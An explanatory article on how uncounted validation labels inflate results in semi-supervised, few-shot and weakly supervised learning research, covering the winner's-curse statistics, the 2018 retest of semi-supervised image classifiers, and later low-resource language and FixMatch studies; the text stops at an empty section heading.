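# Hidden Validation Sets in Few-Shot and Semi-Supervised Learning Research

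## What a validation set does when labels are scarce

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that people have paired with the correct answers, or labels. A program that reads house numbers, for instance, learns from photographs of digits, each labeled with the digit it shows. Labels are often the expensive part because someone has to write them by hand, and in medicine a single label can require a painful or risky test. Researchers have therefore developed several families of methods meant to work with few or no true labels, and papers on these methods usually state how many labels each one needs.

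Researchers usually choose training settings by trying many and keeping whichever scores best on a validation set, a separate batch of labeled examples. If they count only the labels used to train the model, the method appears to need fewer labels than it does. Between 2018 and 2023, critics found uncounted validation labels in semi-supervised image classification, low-resource language processing, few-shot prompting and weak supervision. The question of which labels to count now also arises in experiments on how a weaker supervisor might oversee a stronger AI system.

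### Training, validation and test sets

A common benchmark for classifying digits in house-number photographs has 1,000 labeled images for training and about 7,000 more for validation. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena et al., 2018) scrutinizes this benchmark.

The 1,000 images form the training set. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numerical weights, until the network's answers match the labels. The algorithm does not set the hyperparameters, which the team must choose before or around training. These include the size of each adjustment (the learning rate), the number of steps, and the weight of an extra term in the objective. The score on the training images is a poor guide for choosing them because a large network can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

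So the team trains, say, 20 classifiers, each with different settings, scores them on the 7,000 validation images and keeps the best. This is model selection, which covers any choice among trained models, hyperparameters, prompts or stopping points. Early stopping is model selection within a single training run. The team checks the validation error after every pass through the training data and ends training once the error has not improved for a set number of passes.

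The team leaves a third batch, the test set, untouched until it has made all its choices, then uses it to compute the result reported in the paper. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that test data can reveal overfitting to the training data, but no data is left to reveal overfitting to the test data itself. Teams are less strict in practice, and the same chapter acknowledges that the accuracies reported in the book's own experiments are really validation accuracies.

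Teams use validation labels to choose which weights to keep, though it is easy to leave these labels out of the labeling cost because they never adjust a weight directly. The choice of weights matters most when the training labels are bad. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, networks that learn from partly wrong labels tend to fit the correct ones first and the mistakes only later. Stopping training between those two phases can keep a model from fitting the mistakes. Early stopping helps little when the labels are clean and the classes are clearly separable. Methods that train on cheap, error-prone labels therefore gain most from clean validation labels.

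### Where the spare labels come from

Semi-supervised learning trains on a small labeled set and a much larger unlabeled one. In *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020) put the labeled part at perhaps 1 to 10% of the data. In few-shot learning, the learner gets only a handful of labeled examples of a new task. With a large language model, these are often in the prompt, the model's input text. Weak supervision replaces true labels with cheap ones that may be wrong. In the setup that *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) formalizes, people write labeling functions, which are rules that each assign a label or abstain, and a "label model" combines the results into one weak label per example. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, use "weakly supervised learning" more broadly for any training with incomplete, inexact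 or inaccurate supervision.

Researchers seldom test these methods where labels are truly scarce, because they need many correct labels to measure whether a method works. For semi-supervised learning, they simulate scarcity by taking a fully labeled dataset, keeping the labels on a small part of the training images and ignoring the other labels. In the house-number benchmark, they keep 1,000 labels and treat 64,932 other training images as unlabeled.

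Researchers discard labels only from the training set, so all of the roughly 7,000 validation labels remain, and the simulated user with few labels has seven times as many for choosing settings as for training. A hospital with only 1,000 labeled scans would have no such surplus. If it acquired 7,000 more, it would train on them, as Oliver and colleagues point out. Few-shot and weakly supervised experiments can have a similar surplus when researchers run them on established, fully labeled datasets.

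A hidden validation set is a set of labeled examples that researchers use to make choices about a method but leave out when they report how many labels it needs. The label budget is the total number of labels used for training, tuning and deciding when to stop training. In the running example, the label budget is about 8,000, but the headline figure is 1,000.

### What the uncounted labels contribute

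A hidden validation set distorts results in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is that the team uses the 7,000 labels to learn which settings work, and a real user with 1,000 labels would not know this. The better settings make the classifier more accurate, so the gain will also appear on a fresh test set, but the method as advertised would not deliver it.

Without the surplus labels, a user could hold back 100 of the 1,000 labels for validation or use cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the labels into, say, five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been left out once, and averages the five scores. This uses every label for both training and validation, but takes five times as much computation. The resulting scores are still much noisier than scores on 7,000 images.

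Labels used for validation could instead be used for training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two uses in a pilot experiment in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*. In partial-label learning, each training example comes with several candidate labels, only one of them true. The researchers first used a set of clean, singly labeled images as a validation set for a hyperparameter search. They then compared this with adding the same images to the training data, keeping the default hyperparameters and the same number of training steps. For many of the algorithms, adding the images to the training data worked better. A paper that doesn't count its validation labels may therefore understate how many labels its method used and also omit a stronger baseline that trains on those labels directly.

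### The best of many noisy scores

The other distortion comes from taking a maximum. Suppose the 20 settings make no difference at all, and each of the 20 classifiers has a true accuracy of 90%. Their validation scores will still differ, since each is an estimate from a finite sample. For a classifier with true accuracy a, scored on n images, the standard deviation of the score is

s = √(a(1 − a) / n)

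which comes to 0.36 percentage points for 7,000 images and 3 points for 100. The team keeps the highest of the 20 scores, and the highest is probably one that luck has pushed up. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, use the established name for this bias.

For k equally good candidates whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the size of the bias follows in one step. Write each score as a + s·Z, where Z is a standard normal draw. Since a and s are the same for every candidate, the largest score is a + s times the largest Z, and so

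expected best score − true accuracy = s · m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent standard normals. For two candidates it can be worked out by hand. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them; the average has expectation zero, the distance has expectation 2/√π, and half of that is 0.56. For larger k one integrates numerically:

m(k) = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

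with φ and Φ the normal density and cumulative distribution. This gives 1.03 for four candidates, 1.87 for 20 and about 3.24 for 1,000. With 20 settings and 7,000 validation images, the winner's score overstates its accuracy by about 0.7 points. With 100 images the figure is 5.6 points. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of labels, because m(k) grows slowly.

These assumptions overstate the bias, partly because candidates scored on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so their errors are correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the shared part of the error moves all the scores together and favors no candidate, and the bias falls to s·√(1 − ρ)·m(k). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 5.6 points to 4.0. Early stopping is the extreme case. Twenty settings with 50 checkpoints each yield 1,000 scores, but neighboring checkpoints are nearly the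 same model, so the bias stays well below the 3.24 s expected from 1,000 independent scores.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the excess is largest when the candidates are equally good, since real differences between models can only reduce it. The paper also shows that, for normal errors with any pattern of correlation among equally good models, the bias in the average score shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many validation labels halve it.

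When settings truly differ in accuracy, the two distortions can be compared. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) show that if the candidates' true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation t, then on average a share t² / (t² + s²) of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real and the rest is luck. The table applies this formula to 20 settings with independent errors, whose true accuracies are distributed around 90% with t = 1 point.

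| Validation images | Standard deviation of one score (s) | Winner's true lead over the average setting | Overstatement in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.36 points | 1.76 points | 0.23 points |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 1.35 points | 1.22 points |
| 100 | 3.00 points | 0.59 points | 5.31 points |

A large hidden validation set barely inflates the winner's score, but it adds about 1.2 points of true accuracy that a user with 100 spare labels would not get. A small validation set adds little accuracy and inflates the score a lot. A clean test set removes the inflation, since the winner's luck on the validation images does not carry over to new ones, but it does not remove the accuracy gain. In a paper with thousands of uncounted labels, the distortion is therefore mostly the accuracy gain, unless the paper reports validation scores as results or the test set influenced the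 researchers' choices.

Hu and Tang also measured the overstatement directly. In their experiments, a Qwen language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Each round it produces four rewrites, which the researchers score on a small selection set, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. They measure each instruction's held-out accuracy on a separate set of 600 items. In a pre-registered study, the final instruction's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with a 16-item selection set and by 1 to 5 points with a 256-item set.

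These loops reuse the same items every round, which the simple formula does not cover. For first-round replacements, made before any reuse, the researchers could compare the observed overstatement with a model that builds on the formula. The average overstatement was 9.1 points at 16 items, against a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points at 64 items, against a predicted 3.8. Predictions for single settings missed by several points, so the agreement holds only on average. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

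### Oracle selection

Model selection becomes oracle selection when it uses true labels that the method would not have in real use. Choosing among the 20 digit classifiers with the 7,000 validation labels is oracle selection if the claim is that 1,000 labels suffice, but it would be ordinary model selection if the claim were that 8,000 suffice.

In some fields the mismatch follows from the definition of the problem. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a two-way classifier from positive and unlabeled examples, with no labeled negatives, so accuracy against true labels cannot be calculated within the problem as stated. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) criticizes the field's wide use of that accuracy for selection. Similarly, Wang, Wu and colleagues observe that oracle accuracy with early stopping may be the most common selection rule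 in partial-label learning, although the original definition of the problem allows no cleanly labeled data.

The alternative is to select models using only the data the method is allowed to use. For the digit classifier, that means holding out some of the 1,000 labels for validation or cross-validating over them. For weak supervision, it can mean scoring candidate models against held-out weak labels. Wang and colleagues propose several criteria for partial labels, including the covering rate, which is the fraction of validation examples where the classifier's prediction is in the set of candidate labels. Computing it requires no true labels. They prove that, in expectation, it ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy does when wrong labels enter the candidate sets at random and at a constant rate. Human annotators' errors are less uniform, so the guarantee may not hold for their labels.

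Oracle selection is a legitimate way to estimate roughly how well a method could do if the selection problem were solved. Wang and colleagues report oracle accuracy with early stopping as this kind of upper bound. They also report a restricted version that consults the true labels once per hyperparameter setting, at the last checkpoint, which rules out early stopping. The upper bound becomes a problem when a paper presents it as the performance a user should expect.

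An informative experiment runs one method with one list of candidate settings and selects the winner twice, once by oracle selection and once using only the information available to the method. The difference between the two winners' scores on the same test set is the part of the result that depends on uncounted labels. The experiment also needs a baseline, because a small difference does not prove that the method was worth using. *Stronger Than You Think* includes a model trained only on the validation labels, and weak supervision has to beat that model to justify the work of writing rules.

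## 2018: Semi-supervised image classification retested

Before 2018, researchers tested semi-supervised image classifiers mainly on two benchmarks. One uses the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) and keeps 1,000 labels. The other uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and researchers usually keep the labels of 4,000 training images.

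Error rates on both benchmarks fell quickly. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a leading method of 2015 misclassified 20.40% of the test images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) reported 10.55% in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) reported 4.35% error on house numbers with 250 labels, compared with 2.75% when they trained their network on all 73,257 labels. Results like these suggested that unlabeled images could replace most of the labels.

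### Three baselines for one benchmark

To measure how much the unlabeled images help, researchers also train the network on the labeled images alone. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) reported that their network's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 34.85% when it was trained on 4,000 labeled images alone and 12.36% when it also learned from the other images without their labels.

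Tarvainen and Valpola used a similar 13-layer network and got a label-only error of 20.66%. They kept the hyperparameters of their semi-supervised runs but stopped after 30,000 training steps instead of 150,000 to prevent overfitting. Sajjadi and colleagues had reached 13.60% from labels alone by distorting the training images more heavily and changing how the network pools information. Laine and Aila remarked that this baseline was better than any earlier semi-supervised result.

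After adding unlabeled images, the three teams reached similar error rates of 12.36%, 12.31% and 11.29%. The improvement was 22 points for the first team, 8 for the second and 2 for the third, mostly because their baselines differed so much. Miyato and colleagues' comparison of methods without image distortions includes no label-only network for these benchmarks.

The teams also treated validation labels differently. Tarvainen and Valpola set aside a tenth of the training images for validation and kept all their labels, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and about 7,300 for SVHN. In an appendix, they acknowledge that a real user would have no such set and describe the setup as common practice. They reused hyperparameters from earlier papers where possible to reduce the risk of overfitting to the validation labels.

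Miyato and colleagues tuned only one hyperparameter and used only 1,000 validation labels on each benchmark. On CIFAR-10 they took those labels out of the 4,000, so they reached their 10.55% error rate with a method tuned within its stated label budget, although they borrowed the network's design from earlier papers on the same benchmark. On SVHN they used the validation labels in addition to the 1,000 training labels, for a total of 2,000.

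### How the methods learn from unlabeled images

The methods in the 2018 retest all add one term to the usual training objective:

total loss = classification loss on labeled images + w · (penalty computed without labels)

The weight w is a hyperparameter, and most of the methods have others besides.

The Pi-Model, one of two methods in Laine and Aila's paper, passes each training image through the network twice and penalizes the squared difference between the two sets of class probabilities. The two outputs differ because the algorithm randomly shifts the image by a few pixels and switches off random units inside the network (dropout). A small shift does not change what the image shows, so the two outputs should agree, and the penalty does not require a label. Laine and Aila raised the penalty's weight, w, slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data. When they raised it too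 fast, the network easily got stuck in a state where it did not classify anything meaningfully.

In the Pi-Model, the network's own unstable output serves as its target. Mean Teacher, Tarvainen and Valpola's method, takes the target from a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the first network's weights θ:

teacher weights at step t = α · (teacher weights at step t − 1) + (1 − α) · θ at step t

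With α = 0.999 the teacher changes slowly, and its predictions are usually more accurate than those of the network in training.

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) replaces the random distortions with the small change that would alter the prediction most. Let D(r) measure how much the prediction for image x changes when r is added to its pixels. D is smallest at r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. The algorithm instead starts from a tiny random r, computes the gradient g of D, and changes the image by ε · g / ‖g‖, where the hyperparameter ε sets the size of the change. The penalty is the distance between the predictions for the original and altered images.

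Entropy minimization pushes the network to make confident predictions. For class probabilities f₁ to f_K, the penalty is the entropy, −Σ f_k log f_k, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and largest when the probability is spread evenly. The penalty is meant to keep the boundary between classes away from the images, but a flexible network can also lower it by bending the boundary around individual images. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped clusters, Oliver and colleagues found that the network did this, and its boundary cut through the clusters. Entropy minimization has worked better in combination with other methods. Miyato and colleagues got their 10.55% by adding an entropy penalty to VAT.

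Pseudo-labeling treats the network's own guesses as labels. Lee's version in *Pseudo-Label* takes the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label, which Lee considered equivalent in effect to an entropy penalty. Oliver and colleagues used only guesses with a probability above 0.95.

### One network and one tuning budget

Oliver and colleagues, then at Google Brain, reimplemented these methods with the same 28-layer network, WRN-28-2, which has about half as many parameters as the networks in most of the earlier papers. Every run lasted 500,000 training steps on batches of 100 images.

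They gave each method, including the label-only baseline, 1,000 trials of automated hyperparameter search, which uses a statistical model of earlier trials' scores to choose the next settings to try. They then simplified the winning settings by hand into defaults that worked on both benchmarks. Only VAT's ε had to differ, at 6.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN.

The search used the standard validation sets, with 5,000 labels for CIFAR-10 and 7,325 for SVHN. The researchers did not stop any run early, but they reported the test error at the point where validation error was lowest, which is effectively early stopping and uses the same labels. By the definition in the previous section, the label budgets for both the baseline and the semi-supervised methods were 9,000 on CIFAR-10 and 8,325 on SVHN.

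The test error rates are below. The pseudo-labeling figures come from a GitHub reimplementation, *realistic ssl evaluation pytorch*, which lists the original results beside its own.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 training labels | SVHN, 1,000 training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labeling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Pi-Model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
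| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimization | 13.13% | 5.35% |

The reimplementation covers every method in the table except pseudo-labeling. Its error rates on CIFAR-10 are within 0.2 points of the table's, including 20.35% for the label-only baseline. On SVHN they differ by up to 0.8 points. The methods rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

### How much of the gain survived

Every method still beat the label-only baseline. The gains were smaller than in the original papers, by amounts that varied a great deal:

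| Method and benchmark | Original paper | Gain (points) | Retest | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-Model, CIFAR-10 | 34.85% → 12.36% | 22.49 | 20.26% → 16.37% | 3.89 |
| Pi-Model, SVHN | 19.30% → 4.82% | 14.48 | 12.83% → 7.19% | 5.64 |
| Mean Teacher, CIFAR-10 | 20.66% → 12.31% | 8.35 | 20.26% → 15.87% | 4.39 |
| Mean Teacher, SVHN | 12.32% → 3.95% | 8.37 | 12.83% → 5.65% | 7.18 |

In the retest, about a sixth of the Pi-Model's original gain on CIFAR-10 remained, compared with about six sevenths of Mean Teacher's gain on SVHN. The difference comes largely from the original baselines. Tarvainen and Valpola's label-only error rates were already within about half a point of the retest's, so a better baseline could do little to reduce Mean Teacher's gain. The Pi-Model's gain on CIFAR-10 shrank by 18.6 points, 14.6 because the retest's baseline was better and 4.0 because the Pi-Model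 itself did worse on the new network than on the old one.

The retest changed both the baseline's network and its tuning, and it does not separate their effects. Tarvainen and Valpola's result suggests that training settings mattered more, since they reduced the error to 20.66% with ostensibly the same network as Laine and Aila. Their main stated change was to stop training earlier. A large network can memorize 4,000 images quickly, and training on labels alone lacks the consistency penalty that restrains the network in the semi-supervised runs. Settings that suit the semi-supervised method can therefore be poor for the baseline, which needs its own hyperparameter search.

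### Strong results without unlabeled images

Oliver and colleagues also tested how low an error they could reach with 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and no unlabeled ones. After extensive experimentation, they chose a large Shake-Shake network, which randomly mixes the outputs of duplicate branches during training to discourage memorization, and blanked out a square patch of each training image. Error averaged 13.4% over five runs, close to the 13.13% that the best semi-supervised method reached on the smaller network.

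Oliver and colleagues acknowledged that comparing methods across different networks is unfair, and used their comparison to argue that researchers should test all methods on the same network. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, asked why they had not applied semi-supervised learning to the stronger network too. Tarvainen and Valpola had already done something similar. Their Mean Teacher method, on a Shake-Shake network, had 6.28% error with 4,000 labels, less than half the 13.4% that the stronger network had without unlabeled images. The two experiments differ in training details, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that unlabeled images help a strong network as well.

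Transfer learning was a stronger baseline. The team first trained WRN-28-2 on more than a million labeled ImageNet photographs, shrunk to CIFAR-10's resolution, and then on the 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images. The error was 12.09%, lower than any semi-supervised method achieved on that network, even though the team had not tuned any settings for this experiment.

Many ImageNet classes overlap with those in CIFAR-10, including over a hundred breeds of dog. When the team removed 252 similar classes and repeated the experiment, the error rose to 12.91%, still slightly below 13.13%. Transfer from ImageNet to house numbers did not give convincing results, so the advantage depends on having a related dataset. Transfer learning also uses far more labels than any method in the table, but these labels already exist and are free to reuse, and papers usually disclose using them.

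Another experiment tested unlabeled images from classes outside the task. In the standard benchmarks, every "unlabeled" photograph belongs to one of the ten classes, and researchers know this only because somebody once labeled it. Oliver and colleagues trained networks to recognize CIFAR-10's six animal classes from 2,400 labels, and drew the unlabeled images from four classes, some of which were not among the six. When the mismatch was large, adding unlabeled images could make a network less accurate than one trained on the labeled images alone. The team did not retune the hyperparameters and thought that doing so might narrow the gap. Still, a user who collects photographs from the internet would have to filter them, and the benchmark's label count leaves out that work.

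### How many validation labels a comparison needs

The results so far rest on thousands of validation labels. To find out whether a user with few labels could make the same choices, Oliver and colleagues began with a calculation. Let e be a network's true error rate and ê its measured error rate on n random images. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

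P(|ê − e| < p) > 1 − 2 · exp(−2np²)

For 95% confidence, set 2 · exp(−2np²) to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(40) / (2p²)

With a margin p of one percentage point, this gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 images. Oliver and colleagues rounded this to nearly 20,000 and called the estimate disheartening because many differences between methods are around one point or less. On SVHN, Mean Teacher and VAT are 0.02 points apart.

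The bound is much too pessimistic for this case. The usual normal approximation to the distribution of ê gives

n = 1.96² · e(1 − e) / p²

For an error rate of 5%, roughly that of the best methods on SVHN, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,800. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number ten times as large, partly because it does not use the error rate. It has to hold even for a network that is wrong half the time, whose score varies the most from sample to sample. At e = 50% the normal approximation gives 9,600 images, which explains a factor of about five. The remaining factor of two arises because the inequality is guaranteed for any sample size and any scores between 0 and 1, which makes it conservative.

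Even 1,800 images are more than the 1,000 training labels in the SVHN benchmark. A user who set aside a tenth of those labels for validation would have 100 images and a margin of error of about 4.3 points. At the 15% error typical of CIFAR-10 in the retest, a one-point margin requires about 4,900 images, so the standard CIFAR-10 validation set of 5,000 is barely large enough.

Oliver and colleagues then tested this directly, using networks they had already trained with each method on SVHN. They drew ten random validation sets of a given size from the full set of 7,325 images and computed the mean and standard deviation of each network's error across the ten. With 1,000 validation images, as many as the training labels, they could distinguish some of the methods. Ten separate sets of this size would need 10,000 images, so the sets must have overlapped, which makes the spread look slightly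 smaller than it is. With 100 images they could not tell the methods apart, as expected, because the standard deviation of a single score at this size is about 2.3 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst semi-supervised methods on SVHN.

Oliver and colleagues also considered the objection that a user only needs to know which network is better, and that errors the networks share do not affect the ranking. They repeated the analysis with the difference between each network's error and the Pi-Model's error on the same images. With small validation sets, the spread of these differences was still larger than the differences between the methods.

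A short calculation gives a sense of how much the pairing can help. Let δ be the true difference between two networks' error rates, and d the share of images on which exactly one of them is wrong. Each image adds 1, −1 or 0 to the difference, so the variance per image is d − δ², and the expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors when

n = 3.84 · (d − δ²) / δ²

On SVHN, Mean Teacher and VAT with entropy minimization differ by 0.30 points. If their errors were independent, d would be about 10.4% and n about 44,000. If they mostly failed on the same images and d were 3%, n would be about 12,800. The Pi-Model and Mean Teacher differ by 1.54 points, so with d = 4% about 640 images would be enough. That fits the finding that 1,000 images can separate some of the methods. With 100 images, the standard error of the 1.54-point difference would be 2.0 points, so the better method would often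 score lower.

### Ranking methods and tuning them

Oliver and colleagues concluded that model selection may not be feasible with realistically small validation sets. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they used the small sets only to rank a handful of trained networks whose settings they had all chosen with 7,325 labels. They never reran the hyperparameter search with 100 or even 1,000 labels. The gains in the retest shrank mainly because the baseline got the same amount of tuning. Both sides kept the large validation set, so the smaller gains do not measure what the hidden validation labels had contributed.

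Failing to rank two methods also matters less than it sounds. If a user cannot rank two networks because they differ by only 0.3 points, choosing the worse one adds only 0.3 points of error. Hyperparameter settings can differ by much more, and even a small validation set can rule out one that adds ten points of error. In Tarvainen and Valpola's tests on SVHN with 250 labels, good values for the weight of the consistency penalty and for the teacher's averaging rate spanned roughly a factor of ten, and performance deteriorated quickly outside that range.

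In the previous section's example of 20 settings, choosing with 100 validation images captured only about a third of the accuracy gain that 7,000 images gave. That example assumed a standard deviation of one point in the settings' true accuracies. With three points, the share rises to about 70%, or 4.0 points out of 5.6. So the loss from a small validation set depends on how sensitive the method is to its settings, which the 2018 experiments did not measure.

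Tuning with few validation labels might also hurt the semi-supervised methods more than the label-only baseline, in which case the retest still overstates their advantage. The baseline had mainly general settings to tune, such as the learning rate. The semi-supervised methods also had the weight of the penalty, and some had more, such as VAT's ε and the weight of the entropy term. However, nearly the same defaults worked on both benchmarks, which suggests that some of the methods need little tuning on a new dataset.

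The same NeurIPS reviewer had suggested tuning each method on a validation set about 10% of the size of the training set and then reporting the test error. The published paper does not include this experiment. It advises against heavy tuning on an unrealistically large validation set, and recommends semi-supervised learning when, among other conditions, the labeled set is large enough to estimate validation accuracy. In *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023), Huang, Jiang and colleagues tuned with validation sets no larger than the training set and found the tuning worthwhile.

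## 2019 to 2026: Tuning with small or borrowed validation sets

The 2018 retest let every method keep its large validation set, so it could not measure how much that set helped. Kann, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, removed one use of the validation set and measured the difference. They studied low-resource languages, which have little labeled text. Researchers in this field often simulated scarcity as image researchers did, by shrinking only the training set. Among the experiments Kann and colleagues list, one used 5,000 training examples and 12,000 to 46,000 validation examples, and another used 100 training examples and 1,000 validation examples.

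### Stopping points borrowed from other languages

Most of these experiments used the validation set for early stopping. Kann and colleagues instead borrowed the number of epochs (passes through the training data) from other languages. They trained a model for each of several "development languages", used that language's validation set to find the best epoch, and averaged the results. If the best epochs for two development languages were 14 and 18, they would train the model for a third language for 16 epochs.

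They then trained the third language's model once and saved it twice, at epoch 16 and at the epoch that scored best on its own validation set, say 19. The two saved models therefore differ only in how long they were trained. When a development language was the target, the team left it out of the average.

They repeated earlier experiments on three tasks. Morphological inflection produces a requested form of a word from its dictionary form, historical normalization modernizes old spellings, and transliteration moves names from one script to another. The changes in the table were calculated from unrounded accuracies.

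| Task | Languages or datasets | Accuracy, own validation set | Accuracy, borrowed epoch | Average change (points) | Largest change (points) | Borrowed epoch worse / equal / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 103 | 51.3% | 50.0% | −1.4 | −18.0 | 72 / 8 / 23 |
| Normalization | 10 | 74.9% | 74.2% | −0.7 | −2.4 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Transliteration | 5 | 21.8% | 22.3% | +0.5 | +1.3 | 0 / 3 / 2 |

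The 18-point drop was in Azeri inflection. The model scored 64% at epoch 217, where training would have stopped based on Azeri's own validation set, and 46% at the borrowed epoch, 324. This drop is the largest of 103 differences, so some of it is probably luck.

The direction of the effect varied, but the evidence that a validation set can hurt is weak. In three of the five transliteration languages, both stopping rules selected the same epoch and so gave the same model. The whole average gain comes from Bengali and Kannada, where the two stopping points were at most two epochs apart.

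The accuracy lost by borrowing a validation set had little to do with how far apart the two stopping epochs were. On one of the German normalization datasets, stopping at epoch 42 instead of 43 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while in English, stopping at 43 instead of 26 lowered it by 0.2. Accuracy can jump from one epoch to the next, and a large validation set helps to identify the good epochs.

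Kann and colleagues tested only early stopping. They kept the hyperparameters of the original papers, so their results still depend on any validation labels used to choose those settings. They also did not move the freed validation examples into training, as a real user would. Where the training and validation sets are the same size, that would double the training data and might more than make up for a loss of 1.4 points.

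They concluded that research on low-resource languages should stop using large validation sets when it considers real-world settings. They conceded that standard practice might be good enough for comparing methods under equal conditions, when absolute accuracy is not the main concern. That holds only if every method loses about the same amount of accuracy without the validation set. They used only one model per task, so they could not test this.

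### Smaller and machine-translated validation sets

Borrowing a stopping point requires labeled data in several other languages. Hedderich, Adelani and colleagues (2020, *Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models*), working on Hausa, isiXhosa and Yorùbá, suggested the simpler remedy of shrinking the validation set by the same factor as the training set. At the smallest size, they used ten labeled sentences for training and ten for validation. They tuned hyperparameters on English data.

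The smaller validation sets had only a small effect on performance. With the validation set included, the smallest setting uses 20 labeled sentences instead of ten. Annotators needed about a minute per sentence to mark names and six seconds to assign a topic, so labeling the extra ten takes at most about ten minutes.

In *AmericasNLI*, Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021) measured a larger effect in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another. In their best approach, they fine-tuned a multilingual model on Spanish training examples machine-translated into each language. They also machine-translated the validation set they used for early stopping. Accuracy averaged 49.12%, against 33% for guessing.

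When they instead used a correctly translated validation set, which they called an oracle, to decide when to stop training, accuracy rose by 2.34 points on average. It rose in all ten languages, with the largest gain, 7.28 points, in Asháninka. Asháninka, Rarámuri and Otomí had the three largest gains, and their machine translations were among the worst by the team's own measure. A badly translated validation set is a poor guide to when to stop training, and a correct one helps more when the translations are worse. Correct text in each language was scarce, but labels were not, because they came with the Spanish examples.

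### One setting for every dataset

Some image researchers responded by tuning less. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) set the weight of the unlabeled term to 1 in most experiments. They distorted the unlabeled images with RandAugment, which picks image transformations at random from a list. An earlier technique, AutoAugment, needed labeled images to search for the best combination of transformations.

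*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) pseudo-labels a lightly distorted version of an unlabeled image if the network gives its predicted class a probability of at least 0.95. It then trains the network to predict that label for a heavily distorted version of the same image. The team used the same values of seven hyperparameters, including the threshold, the learning rate and the number of steps, for every number of labels and every dataset except ImageNet.

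FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. With 40 labels, four per class, the better of its two versions had an error rate of 11.39%. The best method in the 2018 retest had needed 4,000 labels to reach 13.13% with the same network design. A realistic validation set taken from 40 labels would be too small for tuning seven hyperparameters, so these results depend on settings that came from somewhere else.

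At least some of the evidence for using those settings on CIFAR-10 came from CIFAR-10 itself. Sohn and colleagues varied the threshold and other settings on a single split of the dataset with 250 training labels, on which the default settings gave 4.84% error. A threshold of 0.95 did best, 0.97 and 0.99 were nearly as good, and a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The reported count of 250 labels excludes the additional labeled images needed to measure these error rates. For a user who would otherwise have picked a low threshold, those extra labels improve accuracy by about 1.5 points.

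Other choices can depend on extra labels in less obvious ways. Xie and colleagues chose distortions that had already worked well in supervised learning, where researchers had evaluated them with full sets of labels. General training settings also affect results. Mean Teacher's error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels was 15.87% in the 2018 retest, but 9.19% when Sohn and colleagues ran it with the same network design and their own training procedure. The two teams' code may differ in other ways, but the gap of almost seven points is larger than the gain Oliver and colleagues had measured for Mean Teacher.

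Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labeled image per class. Median accuracy was 64% with random images, 78% with the ten most typical images, and 10%, no better than guessing, with untypical ones. The typicality ranking came from earlier work that had trained many models on all of CIFAR-10's labels, so the 78% is the result of oracle selection applied to the training set. The team said they did not regard this as a practical way of choosing images.

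Borrowed settings are legitimate for a dataset that played no part in choosing them. A user with a new dataset can copy the 0.95 threshold without using extra labels, just as a user with a new language can copy epoch 16. The stated label budget is accurate as long as nobody changed the settings after seeing scores on the new dataset. The settings may still not work there.

Settings that work on other benchmarks may not work on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Sohn and colleagues excluded ImageNet from the settings they shared across datasets, and Xie and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN but 0.5 for ImageNet. Standard benchmarks also resemble one another more than they resemble a hospital's images, so success on several benchmarks is weak evidence that the same settings will work on those images.

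### Validation sets of 200 and 1,000 images

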